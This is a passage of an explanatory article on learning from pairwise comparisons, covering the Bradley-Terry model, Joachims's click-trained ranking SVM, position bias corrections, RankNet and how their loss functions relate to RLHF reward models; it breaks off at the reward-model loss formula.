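# Dueling bandits, learning to rank from clicks, and the origins of RLHF

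## Learning from choices instead of scores

Learning from pairwise comparisons is a family of methods in statistics and machine learning. The data are judgments that one of two options is better, with no score for either, and are usually used to produce a ranking or a set of scores. Statisticians have studied these methods since the 1920s, and two groups of computer scientists later built large systems on them.

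From 2002 on, Thorsten Joachims of Cornell University and his colleagues trained search engines on their users' clicks. Clicks are implicit feedback, meaning that they reveal users' preferences without anyone having to ask. For example, someone who skips two results and clicks the third probably liked the third better. From 2017 on, the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind, and later Anthropic, showed people pairs of outputs from an AI system, asked which was better, and trained the system on the answers. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used it on chatbots such as ChatGPT.

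### Why people compare better than they score

When someone rates a web page from 1 to 5, the rating depends on both the page and what that person thinks a 4 means. Choosing the better of two pages doesn't depend on how the person uses the scale.

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, compared choices with grades as ways of judging search results. Six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages worked through 51 queries from the company's search logs. They graded each page on a five-point scale from Bad to Perfect for some queries, and chose between two pages shown side by side for others. When one assessor preferred page A to page B, another assessor agreed about 76% of the time. When the researchers turned the grades into preferences, so that a page graded Good beat a page graded Fair, agreement was only about 66%. The median time was 2.87 seconds for a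 choice and 6.33 seconds for a grade.

Some of that gap depends on ties. Two pages with the same grade yield no preference, and the researchers treated these ties as coin flips. If assessors would have agreed on more than about 80% of the ties, the grades would have shown more agreement than the choices. Each choice was faster than a grade, but 15 pages need only 15 grades and make 105 pairs. The assessors were consistent enough for a sorting procedure to skip most of the pairs (someone who preferred A to B and B to C also preferred A to C in over 99% of cases), and with a shortcut for plainly bad pages, about 40 choices were enough. At the median speeds, those choices would take nearly two minutes and grading a little over a minute and a half, so comparing improved agreement in this study but did not save time.

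Comparisons can be more accurate than scores, despite an old argument that scores should contain at least as much information because they can be sorted into an order. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned to give numbers or compare pairs. For distances between cities, participants got 17% of direct comparisons wrong, while 46% of the comparisons derived from other participants' numbers were wrong. For the relevance of image-search results, which has no right answer, participants disagreed with each other on 22% of direct comparisons and 27% of those derived from scores. For advertising taglines, the two rates were closer, at 29% and 31%. The median time for the whole relevance task was 105 seconds with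 comparisons and 185 seconds with scores.

Shah and colleagues argue that people do not compare two things by privately scoring each one and subtracting. Comparing is a separate and often easier mental act, so the argument from sorting does not apply. They also caution that one comparison carries only a single bit of information, while a score between 0 and 100 can carry several. In their mathematical analysis, the error of the final estimates falls at the same rate with either method as judgments accumulate, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is. They advise trying both on a few items with known answers before collecting the rest.

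In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues had 15 experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings using both comparisons and ratings. The experts agreed more on the order of the paintings when comparing them (Kendall's W of 0.795, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when rating them (0.697). They made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalized the numbers. However, comparisons could not show whether a painting deserved a 2 or a 4, so the researchers set the scale using the paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed.

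The advantage of comparing over scoring may be specific to human judges. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports the reverse for language models used as judges. Adding a distracting feature to an answer, such as a more assertive tone, flipped the models' pairwise choices far more often than it changed the order of their absolute scores. Search researchers now take the human result as a starting point. Yan, Luo and colleagues open *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) by stating that assessors compare faster and more accurately than they grade.

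### From comparisons to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A pile of comparisons is awkward to use directly. To sort a thousand pages, or to tell a learning system how well it did, one wants a number for each item. The most common way to get one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden score and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between the two scores. With *a* for the score of A and *b* for the score of B:

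P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the stronger item a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Statisticians also write the model with positive strengths, *p* = exp(*a*) and *q* = exp(*b*), so the formula becomes *p* / (*p* + *q*). An item three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time.

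In practice, the outcomes are known, and a computer looks for the scores that make them most probable. If A has won three of four comparisons with B, the best estimate of the gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If A has won all four, there is no best finite estimate, because a larger gap always fits better. Finite estimates therefore require that, however the items are divided into two groups, at least one item in each group has beaten an item in the other.

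Adding 10 to every score in the model changes no probability, so the scores have no natural zero. Zhao and colleagues filled this same gap with ratings. The missing zero doesn't matter for a search engine, which needs only an order to sort results, or for a system that learns to pick the best answer to a question, since adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer is best. The model also makes odds multiply, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The model can therefore predict comparisons nobody has made, but it cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

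The mathematician Ernst Zermelo set out the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently. The psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with a bell curve in place of the logistic function, and in practice the two usually give very similar results. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts this history and collects some two dozen separate derivations, from psychological theories of choice to the mathematics of sudden-death play-offs. The uses also varied widely, and *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley's later review of the field, singled out food technology, marketing research and sports.

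### Ranking, bandits and policies

In search engineering, learning to rank means training a function to score items so that sorting by score gives a good order. For the query "cheap flights to Lisbon", the function might score each page using how often the query's words occur on it and how many other sites link to it. Comparisons are natural training data because if people prefer page A to page B, the training procedure can adjust the function until A scores higher. Carterette and colleagues named two methods that already worked this way in 2008, ranking support vector machines and RankNet, a neural network for ordering search results.

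Learning to rank in this form starts from a fixed set of judgments, but in a live search engine, the results shown today determine what its operators can learn from today's clicks. The simplest mathematical version of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines it as a setting where a learner repeatedly picks one option from a set and sees a noisy numerical reward for that option alone. Suppose a search engine has three candidate ranking functions. For each query, it uses one of them and records whether the user clicked, but its operators never find out what that user would have done with the other two.

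Exploration means trying an option to learn about it, even though another looks better at the moment. In the example, the engine would sometimes use a ranking function that did poorly on its first twenty queries, in case those results were bad luck. Exploitation means using whatever has worked best so far. Regret is the total loss from showing options worse than the best one while learning. If the best ranking function earns a click on 50% of queries and another earns one on 30%, each query that goes to the weaker function adds 0.2 to the regret, so a hundred such queries lose about 20 clicks. A good algorithm makes regret grow more slowly than the number of queries, so the average loss per query shrinks towards zero.

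All of this assumes that a single result page can be given a meaningful score. When only comparisons are available, the learner faces what Joachims and his student Yisong Yue named the dueling bandit problem. At each step, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won a noisy comparison.

Reinforcement learning is the wider field of learning by trial and error from rewards, including cases where one action changes the situation for the next. The system learns a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. A search engine's policy takes a query and returns a page of results. A chatbot's policy is the language model itself, which takes a conversation and returns a reply.

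### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on InstructGPT, gives the standard description of RLHF for language models. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train an existing language model to imitate them. Second, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people say which they prefer, and the developers train a reward model on those judgments. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, and it is trained to score the preferred answer above the other. Third, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. This step needs no new human labels. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors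 for the work and used some 13,000 prompts in the first step, 33,000 in the second and 31,000 in the third. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

The link between the second step and the third is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe as the prevalent way to learn a reward from comparisons. A reward model therefore looks much like a learned ranking function, since both score items and can learn from which of two items should score higher. But a search engine uses the score to sort existing pages, while RLHF uses it as the target for a system that writes new text. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model trained to predict comparisons may be a poor guide for training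 a policy.

### The question of influence

This likeness could mean that the work on search shaped how AI laboratories framed learning from comparisons, or that both drew on older statistics. Accounts from within the RLHF field point to origins other than search. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the method to recent literature and to economics, philosophy and optimal control. *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course adds reinforcement learning to the list. Kaufmann and colleagues begin their account in 2011 with preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns behavior from comparisons. These writers know the field well, but a field's own history can omit an influence. Checking for one requires evidence from the papers themselves, and the available kinds of evidence differ considerably in strength.

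Citations are the most direct evidence of influence. A citation shows that the authors knew of a work when they published, though they may have included it out of courtesy or because a reviewer asked. The wording around a citation matters more than its presence. Ouyang and colleagues plainly acknowledge a debt when they write that their methodology "follows that of" two earlier OpenAI papers. They also say that work on dialogue, translation and semantic parsing influenced RLHF for language, but this is much weaker evidence because they don't specify what came from where. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, since authors seldom cite what they regard as common knowledge.

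A second-hand citation, where a laboratory paper cites a work that in turn cites the search literature, shows that an idea could have reached the laboratory from search, but not that one did. Reference lists are long, so two or three steps will connect many unrelated papers. The evidence is stronger if the intermediate paper took a specific idea from search and the laboratory paper took the same idea from the intermediate paper.

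Ideas can spread through people without appearing in a reference list. Eyke Hüllermeier co-wrote both the dueling-bandit survey by Busa-Fekete and colleagues and the RLHF survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, so at least one researcher knew both literatures well. But both papers are surveys, and the later one appeared after InstructGPT. A shared author, student or colleague is evidence of influence on a system only if the connection existed before the design was settled.

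A shared formula is among the weakest evidence that one paper influenced another. Bradley and Terry reproduced Zermelo's model without knowing of it. Hamilton and colleagues also cite a 1988 derivation of the model whose author seems to have been unaware of a similar one from 1986. So a matching equation in a search paper and an AI paper may mean only that both derive from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, or that both sets of authors used the simplest function that turns a difference into a probability. A shared arbitrary detail, one that the mathematics does not require, would be much stronger evidence.

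A shared framing is harder to judge than a shared equation. Two groups may both decide that people cannot supply scores, that comparisons must replace them, and that the system should choose what to compare next. They then have more in common than one equation, but the same obstacle can lead people to the same answer. Kaufmann and colleagues report that two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Hindsight also makes framings look more alike than they were. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of Stanford course slides, presents the choice of chatbot replies as an application of Thompson sampling and dueling bandits. The slides are good evidence that the two problems fit together mathematically, but no evidence that the people who built the first RLHF systems had dueling bandits in mind.

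## Joachims's search engine trained on clicks

The search side of this history begins with *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), in which Joachims trained a ranking function on users' clicks instead of experts' judgments. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarization cites that paper and a 2005 eye-tracking study by Joachims and colleagues, so they are the natural place to look for anything RLHF took directly from search.

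Most earlier methods for learning to rank needed experts to judge pages, which was slow and expensive, and search users rarely agreed to give feedback. But the major search engines were already receiving millions of queries a day. For each query, Joachims logged the words, the results in the order shown, and the links the user clicked. The links led to an intermediate server, which recorded the click and forwarded the user to the page, so collecting the data took no extra work from users or experts.

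### Why a click is not a score

Joachims argued against counting each click in such a log as a vote for the page. His evidence came from LASER, an earlier search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. LASER had run with three ranking methods that people judged to be substantially different in quality. If clicks measured quality, users of the best method should have clicked nearer the top of the list. Over about 1,400 queries, the average position of a clicked link was 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04 for the three methods, differences well within the margins of error of about one position. Joachims attributed this to users looking at the first ten or so results and clicking the most promising of them, however good or bad those are. They would not click a far better page at rank 40 because they would not see it.

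A click can still reveal a comparison. Suppose that someone who wants to know how fast the animal runs searches for "jaguar speed" and gets five results:

1. A Jaguar car dealership
2. Top speeds of Jaguar sports cars
3. An encyclopedia entry on the jaguar
4. The Jacksonville Jaguars football team
5. A list of the fastest land animals

The user clicks only result 3. If people read from the top down, this user saw results 1 and 2 and passed over them, so the click yields two comparisons: 3 beats 1, and 3 beats 2. It yields nothing about 4 and 5, which the user may never have looked at. If the user then clicks result 5 as well, that adds three comparisons, with 5 beating 1, 2 and 4. There is no comparison between 3 and 5, since both got clicks.

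Under Joachims's rule, a clicked result beats every unclicked result above it. In his example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked results 1, 3 and 7, which gives five comparisons (3 beats 2, and 7 beats 2, 4, 5 and 6). The rule makes no use of clicks on the top result, where users click most, because there are no results above it.

### The ranking SVM

Standard learning algorithms did not accept comparisons as training data, so Joachims adapted the support vector machine (SVM), an algorithm that sorts items into two classes. His ranking SVM represents each query-page pair as a list of numbers called features, such as the number of words the two share, and learns a weight for each feature. The score of page A is the weighted sum *w* · *x*(A), where *w* is the list of weights and *x*(A) is the list of features for A.

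Each comparison becomes a constraint on the weights. If A beat B for some query, then:

*w* · *x*(A) ≥ *w* · *x*(B) + 1 − *ξ*, with *ξ* ≥ 0

Ideally, A outscores B by at least 1. Clicks are noisy, though, and usually no set of weights satisfies every comparison, so each constraint has its own slack variable *ξ*, which measures how far the pair falls short. If A outscores B by 1.4, the slack is 0. If A leads by only 0.4, the slack is 0.6, and if B leads by 0.4, it is 1.4. The training procedure looks for the weights that minimize:

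½ *w* · *w* + *C* × (the sum of all the slacks)

A pair in the wrong order always has a slack above 1, so the total slack is never smaller than the number of misordered pairs. Minimizing that number directly is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient way to do it, but a computer can minimize the total slack efficiently. The first term penalizes large weights. Without it, the procedure could multiply every weight by ten, which would make every gap ten times as wide without changing the order of the pages, so the required gap of 1 would be meaningless. The constant *C* sets the balance between small weights and few errors.

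Rearranging the constraint gives *w* · (*x*(A) − *x*(B)) ≥ 1 − *ξ*. Only the difference between the two pages' features matters, so the problem is ordinary SVM classification with one data point per pair, and Joachims could adapt software he already had. The ranking SVM only requires a wide enough gap between the two scores, whereas the Bradley-Terry model turns that gap into a probability. Because the weights belong to features instead of individual pages, the learned function can rank pages that never appeared in the log.

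The method extends earlier work by Ralf Herbrich and colleagues, who placed all items on a single scale. Joachims compared pages only within a query, since a page can be excellent for one query and useless for another. RLHF developers likewise ask people to compare answers to the same prompt, but almost anyone collecting comparisons of answers would do that, so the resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing. The work of Riad Akrour and colleagues is a more definite connection. They were one of the two groups that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011, and they used ranking methods to do it.

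### A test with twenty users

To test the method, Joachims built Striver, a metasearch engine, which combines the results of other search engines and has no index of its own. Striver sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, Altavista and Hotbot, pooled the top 100 links from each, and showed the 50 that its own function scored highest. About 20,000 features described each link. Most recorded facts about its address, such as the website or country it came from, and others its rank in the five engines and how closely its title matched the query.

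Joachims first used the engine for his own searches, collecting 112 queries with clicks during October 2001. Trained on enough of these queries, the ranking SVM got about 10% of the comparisons from the remaining queries wrong. Google's and MSNSearch's rankings got substantially more of them wrong.

On October 31, Joachims opened Striver to about 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund. By November 20 they had supplied 260 queries with at least one click, and he trained a new ranking function on those. Striver then merged the learned ranking with one of three rivals, chosen at random, into a single list that did not show which ranking each link came from. This test ran until December 2. It was an early form of interleaving, which uses clicks on a merged list to infer which ranking users prefer. The third rival, Toprank, listed every engine's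 first result, then every engine's second, and so on.

| Rival ranking | Queries with more clicks on the learned ranking | Queries with more clicks on the rival | Equal or no clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 | 13 | 46 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 18 |
| Toprank | 21 | 9 | 22 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The win over Google is less surprising than it looks, because Striver could draw on Google's ranking and only had to suit 20 people, many of whose queries were for scientific material, while Google had to serve everyone. The learned weights are consistent with this explanation. The largest was for the match between the query and the link's title (0.60), and the next largest was for a place in Google's top ten (0.48). Pages from CiteSeer, an archive of computer science papers, also got a bonus (0.22). Toprank is arguably the fairer comparison because it used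 the same sources without any learning. The experiment is good evidence that a few hundred queries are enough to adapt a ranking to a small group, but it is weak evidence about the public because it had only 180 test queries, all from one research unit.

### Watching people read a results page

Joachims's rule assumes that users read results from the top and consider the ones they skip. The 2002 experiment did not test this assumption, but Joachims, Granka and colleagues did in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). An eye-tracker recorded where Cornell students' eyes came to rest while they used Google to answer ten questions. The questions included who discovered the first modern antibiotic and where to find the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician.

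In the first phase, everyone saw Google's own order, and 29 students had usable eye recordings. The second phase produced usable recordings for 16 more students. An intermediate server left the order unchanged for six of them, swapped the top two results for five, and reversed the whole list for the other five. When asked afterwards, none had suspected anything. Five judges who had not taken part then ranked the results by how promising they looked, because the researchers also considered comparisons more reliable than grades. When two judges both had a preference between a pair of first-phase results, they agreed 89.5% of the time.

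The students did mostly read downward. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases and the first in 74%, but at the fourth in only 48% and the fifth in 22%. So a user who clicks a result has usually seen the ones they skipped above it, but often not the ones below.

Students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more, so attention did not fully explain the clicks. Google's first result may just have been better most of the time, so the researchers compared the clicks with the judges' opinions. In the normal order, when the judges preferred the first result, students clicked only the first 19 times and only the second once. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first five times and only the second twice. With the top two results swapped, the first again got more clicks when the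 judges preferred the second, by ten to seven.

The researchers called this "trust bias" and concluded that users trust the search engine's judgment. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), a longer version of the study, kept the finding that position influences clicks but presented trust only as a conjecture. That is safer, because the experiment recorded what people clicked and not why. Either way, position bias, users' tendency to look at and click results because they are placed high, has at least two sources. People pay less attention to low results, and they click high results more often even when they have looked at the alternatives.

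Clicks also depended on the quality of the other results. In the 2007 figures, judges ranked the results that students clicked 2.10 on average when the list was in its normal order and 2.45 when it was reversed. A click on a poor page of results therefore indicates a weaker result than a click on a good page.

### Five rules for reading clicks

Joachims and colleagues then tested five rules for turning clicks into comparisons. The table below applies each rule to a user's clicks on results 3, 1 and 5, in that order. The percentages are the shares of comparisons that agreed with the judges in the first phase, which used Google's order, and in the second, which reversed it.

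| Rule | Comparisons in the example | Google's order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 2 and 4 | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| The last clicked result beats every skipped result above it | 5 beats 2 and 4 | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 1 beats 3; 5 beats 3 and 1 | 67.2% | 28.6% |
| A clicked result beats a skipped result directly above it | 3 beats 2; 5 beats 4 | 82.3% | 79.5% |
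| A clicked result beats an unclicked result directly below it | 1 beats 2; 3 beats 4; 5 beats 6 | 84.1% | 70.0% |

Joachims's 2002 rule did well. Its accuracy was about nine percentage points below the agreement between two human judges, and it did not change significantly when the researchers tampered with the order of the results. The rule produces a comparison only when a user passes over a higher result, so trust in the search engine's order cannot create one. Restricting the rule to the last click helped slightly, perhaps because people choose more carefully after a disappointing first click. The idea that later clicks are better than earlier ones failed badly on reversed lists. The researchers guessed that people look around more before their first click when the list is bad, so that click is already well informed.

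The last rule in the table had the highest agreement on Google's own order, but the figure is misleading because comparisons with the result below always confirm the order already on the page, and Google's order was mostly right. A user who clicked the first result every time without reading anything would have produced 62.4% agreement. Such comparisons also give a learning algorithm no reason to change the ranking.

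Judges who read the full pages instead of the short summaries agreed with the 2002 rule slightly less often, 78.2% of the time. The longer version added rules for people who rephrase a query. If someone searches for "oed", clicks nothing, then searches for "oxford english dictionary" and clicks a result, that result is presumably also better than the top result of the first search. These comparisons matched the judgments of full pages 85.4% of the time, close to the 86.4% agreement between judges.

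The participants were young, educated and used to searching, and they used a single search engine, so Joachims and colleagues cautioned that others might behave differently. They also noted that their significance tests treat comparisons from the same query as independent, which they may not be. In 2007 they justified reading clicks as choices by citing revealed preference theory from economics, which infers what shoppers value from what they buy. Lambert's history traces RLHF partly to economics too, so some of what RLHF shares with learning from clicks may come from economics rather than from one field influencing the other.

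### Correcting for position

Comparisons with skipped results can only favor a lower result over a higher one. A page that deserves its first place therefore gains nothing from its clicks and loses a comparison whenever someone skips it and clicks a lower result. A ranking function trained on these comparisons alone tends to reverse the list. In 2002, Joachims dealt with this by adding 50 artificial comparisons for every clicked page, each ranking that page above a random other candidate. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016; presented at a conference in 2017) replaced these artificial comparisons with a model of how position affects clicks.

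In the simplest version, a user clicks a result if it is relevant to that user and the user examines it. The chance of examining a result depends only on its rank:

P(click) = P(examined at that rank) × P(relevant)

The chance that a user looks at a result is called the propensity. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for differences in propensity by counting each click as 1 divided by the propensity at its rank. Suppose 1,000 people enter the same query. Page A is at rank 1, where everyone looks, and is relevant to 30% of the 1,000. Page B is at rank 5, where only 20% look, and is relevant to 60%.

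| | Page A (rank 1) | Page B (rank 5) |
|---|---|---|
| People who examine it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Clicks | 300 | 120 |
| Weight per click | 1 / 1.0 = 1 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 600 |

A has more raw clicks, but B has more after weighting. The weighted totals equal the number of people to whom each page is relevant. This holds on average for any propensity above zero. If one person in five examines a result, counting each click five times makes up for the four who never looked. If nobody reaches a result, its propensity is zero and no weight can recover what users would have thought of it.

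To train a ranking function, Joachims and colleagues minimized the sum of the ranks of the relevant results, which pushes relevant pages toward the top. In the example, the sum is 300 × 1 + 600 × 2 = 1,500 with A first and 600 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 1,200 with B first, so B should come first. With raw clicks, the sums would be 540 and 720, and A would wrongly stay on top. The new version of the ranking SVM keeps the old constraints and slack variables but multiplies each click's slacks by that click's weight. It also compares the clicked page with every other candidate, whether or not the user skipped it, which removes the bias against the order shown.

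To measure the propensities, the researchers proposed a small experiment in which the search engine sometimes swaps the top result with one further down. If a page gets clicks from 40% of users at rank 1 and from 8% when the engine moves it to rank 5, the propensity at rank 5 is a fifth of that at rank 1. The ratio is enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change which ranking comes out best. The swaps are needed only for this measurement, and training can use clicks from the normal results page.

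In simulations, the weighted method kept improving as clicks accumulated and approached the performance of a ranking SVM trained on complete expert judgments. The unweighted version barely improved with more data, because extra clicks repeat the same bias, but it was better when there were few clicks. A click at a rank that one user in a hundred examines gets a weight of 100, so a handful of stray clicks can dominate. The researchers limited this by setting a minimum propensity. Overestimating small propensities did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot.

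They then trained on 21 days of clicks from a working search engine for scientific articles, and compared rankings by interleaving. The weighted method beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. It beat the unweighted ranking SVM on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. The second comparison is better evidence for the weighting, since both functions learned from the same clicks.

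### The method in 2025 and 2026

Position still matters a great deal. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) ran tests based on the Chinese search engine Baidu, simulating clicks at rates very close to those in the company's logs. Users clicked the first result 42% of the time, the second 16% and the tenth 4%. These figures reflect both position and quality, since better pages tend to rank higher. Separating the two has become a research field called unbiased learning to rank.

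Most evidence in this field comes from simulations, where users behave as the model assumes. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tested the main corrections on real clicks from Baidu. Position bias was strong by all four measures they used, and correcting for it made click predictions more accurate. But when the rankings were compared with expert judgments, the corrections brought small gains in some setups and losses in others. In one setup, a language model trained without any correction scored 8.48 on a measure that rewards placing good pages near the top, and the same model with inverse propensity weighting scored 7.45. BM25, a standard formula for matching words, scored 9.54, higher than every model trained on clicks.

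The researchers gave several possible reasons. Few of the test queries occurred in the training data, the test included less relevant pages than users normally see, and Baidu's existing ranking was strong. The experts may also have valued different pages than the users did, in which case a method could recover users' preferences correctly and still score badly. The researchers stressed that the findings apply to one dataset, but it is the largest public collection with both real clicks and expert judgments, and the findings weaken the case that the correction works outside simulations. They do not contradict the 2016 live test, which measured success by users' clicks.

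In industry, a common correction is the two-tower model. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) reports that Airbnb, Yandex and YouTube use it. One neural network scores the page, another scores its position, and the model adds the two scores to predict a click. To rank pages, the company uses only the page score. This fails if each page always appears at the same rank, because raising the page's score and lowering its position's score by the same amount leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. The data must include the same page, or very similar pages, at different ranks. A good search engine that rarely changes its order provides few such cases, and it can also magnify the model's errors if the model misdescribes how users behave.

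The simple model from 2016 is still widely used. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, call it foundational and note that many weighting methods still assume it. They object that existing methods give a single best estimate of relevance and position bias without showing how reliable it is, although many different estimates can fit the same clicks. They propose learning a range of plausible values instead. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) objects that most methods combine every kind of user bias into a single propensity, which makes it hard to separate the effects of position and trust. Other methods do without propensities. One, a two-stage method described in *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), outperformed existing corrections on benchmark and industrial data. It also removes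 the effect of position from the held-out clicks that developers use to choose between rankers, which are biased too. In the original tests, reported in *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias* (2025), five of the seven competing methods used some form of propensity weighting.

This line of work showed that people's behavior yields usable comparisons only when the analysis accounts for how the options were presented, including their order, which ones the user saw and what appeared beside them. Many of the methods for doing this have no obvious use in a laboratory that shows a paid contractor two answers and asks which is better, because the contractor is expected to read both. If early RLHF took anything from this work, it is therefore more likely to have been the decision to learn from comparisons than the methods for correcting them.

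## RankNet and the loss function that reward models use

In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (2005), Burges, Shaked and colleagues at Microsoft described RankNet, a system that also trained a ranking function on pairs. Unlike the ranking SVM, RankNet turned the difference between two scores into a probability. OpenAI later trained reward models with the same loss function, the number that training tries to make small. That makes this loss the obvious candidate for a formula that RLHF took from search, if it took one.

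### From a gap to a probability

RankNet is a neural network that takes the features of one page for one query and returns a score. Pairs matter only during training. Once trained, the network scores pages one at a time, because running it on every pair would be too slow for a search engine. With *a* for the score of page A and *b* for the score of page B, the model's probability that A should rank above B is:

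*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. Training compares *P* with a target *T*, the probability that A really is better, using a standard measure called cross-entropy:

Loss = −*T* log *P* − (1 − *T*) log(1 − *P*)

If the label says for certain that A is better, *T* is 1, the second term vanishes, and the loss becomes:

Loss = −log *P* = log(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

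RankNet trains its network by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is *P* − *T*, and the slope with respect to *b* is the same with the opposite sign. When the label is certain (*T* = 1), the size of the slope is 1 − *P*, the probability that the network gave to the wrong order.

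Suppose A has a score of 2, B has a score of 1, and A is the better page. Then *P* is 0.731, the loss is 0.313, and the slope is 0.269 in size, which pushes A's score up and B's down equally. The table compares this pair with others and includes the ranking SVM's loss. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* gives that loss as max(0, 1 − lead). It is known as the hinge loss and is the slack from Joachims's constraints.

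| Lead of the better page | *P* | RankNet loss | Size of RankNet's slope | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 | 2 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 | 4 |

The hinge loss is zero once the lead reaches 1, while RankNet's loss keeps falling as the lead widens, but more and more slowly. When a pair is badly wrong, both losses grow roughly linearly with the size of the error. Burges and colleagues expected this to make RankNet less sensitive to wrong labels than it would be with a squared error.

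The target can also lie between 0 and 1, such as 0.75 if three of four judges prefer A. Burges and colleagues suggested measuring targets this way but did not do so. They tried a target of 0.5 for tied pages on artificial data, where it made little difference, and otherwise treated every label as certain.

### Grades from human experts

RankNet learned from human grades rather than clicks. The researchers had 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, each with up to 1,000 pages that a simpler ranker had retrieved. For every query, people had graded at least one page from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match). Microsoft's *RankNet*, a retrospective that Burges wrote a decade later, describes these graders as human experts. The training procedure paired pages that had different grades for the same query, so the comparisons were derived from scores like those that Carterette and colleagues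 later found to be less consistent than direct choices.

Microsoft had originally collected the grades to evaluate highly ranked pages, so a page graded "poor" was sometimes quite relevant. To give the network clearer examples of bad results, the researchers added randomly chosen ungraded pages and treated them as irrelevant. This produced about 3.5 million training pairs from 384,314 pages, each described by 569 features.

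They measured the results with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives each page credit for its grade, with less credit further down the list. A page graded 5 earns 31 points at rank 1, half as many at rank 3 and a quarter at rank 15. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1. Over the first 15 results on 2,834 test queries, a RankNet with one hidden layer of ten units averaged 0.488 and a version without a hidden layer 0.477. The best competitor, RankProp, a neural network trained on single pages, averaged 0.460, and the other three ranged from 0.327 to 0.454. These figures are low partly because only about 1% of the test pages had grades, so a good ungraded page counted as a mistake.

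The version without a hidden layer gives the most informative comparison with RankProp, which also had no hidden layer and differed mainly in how it learned. Its lead of 0.017 is modest, with margins of error of about 0.01 on each side. The further gain from adding a hidden layer was not statistically significant. The researchers did not test the ranking SVM or cite Joachims. They started from the work of Herbrich and colleagues, which Joachims had also extended, so RankNet seems to share an origin with the ranking SVM rather than derive from it.

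RankNet was also faster to train than the system it replaced at Microsoft, taking a couple of hours on one machine instead of several days on a cluster. Liu (2009) wrote in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval* that RankNet was probably the first learning-to-rank algorithm used in commercial search engines.

### The same loss in a reward model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarize posts from the website Reddit. Their reward model is a language model with an added output for the score. For a post *x*, a preferred summary *y* and a rejected summary *z*, with the notation slightly simplified, its loss is:

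Loss = −average of log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *z*))

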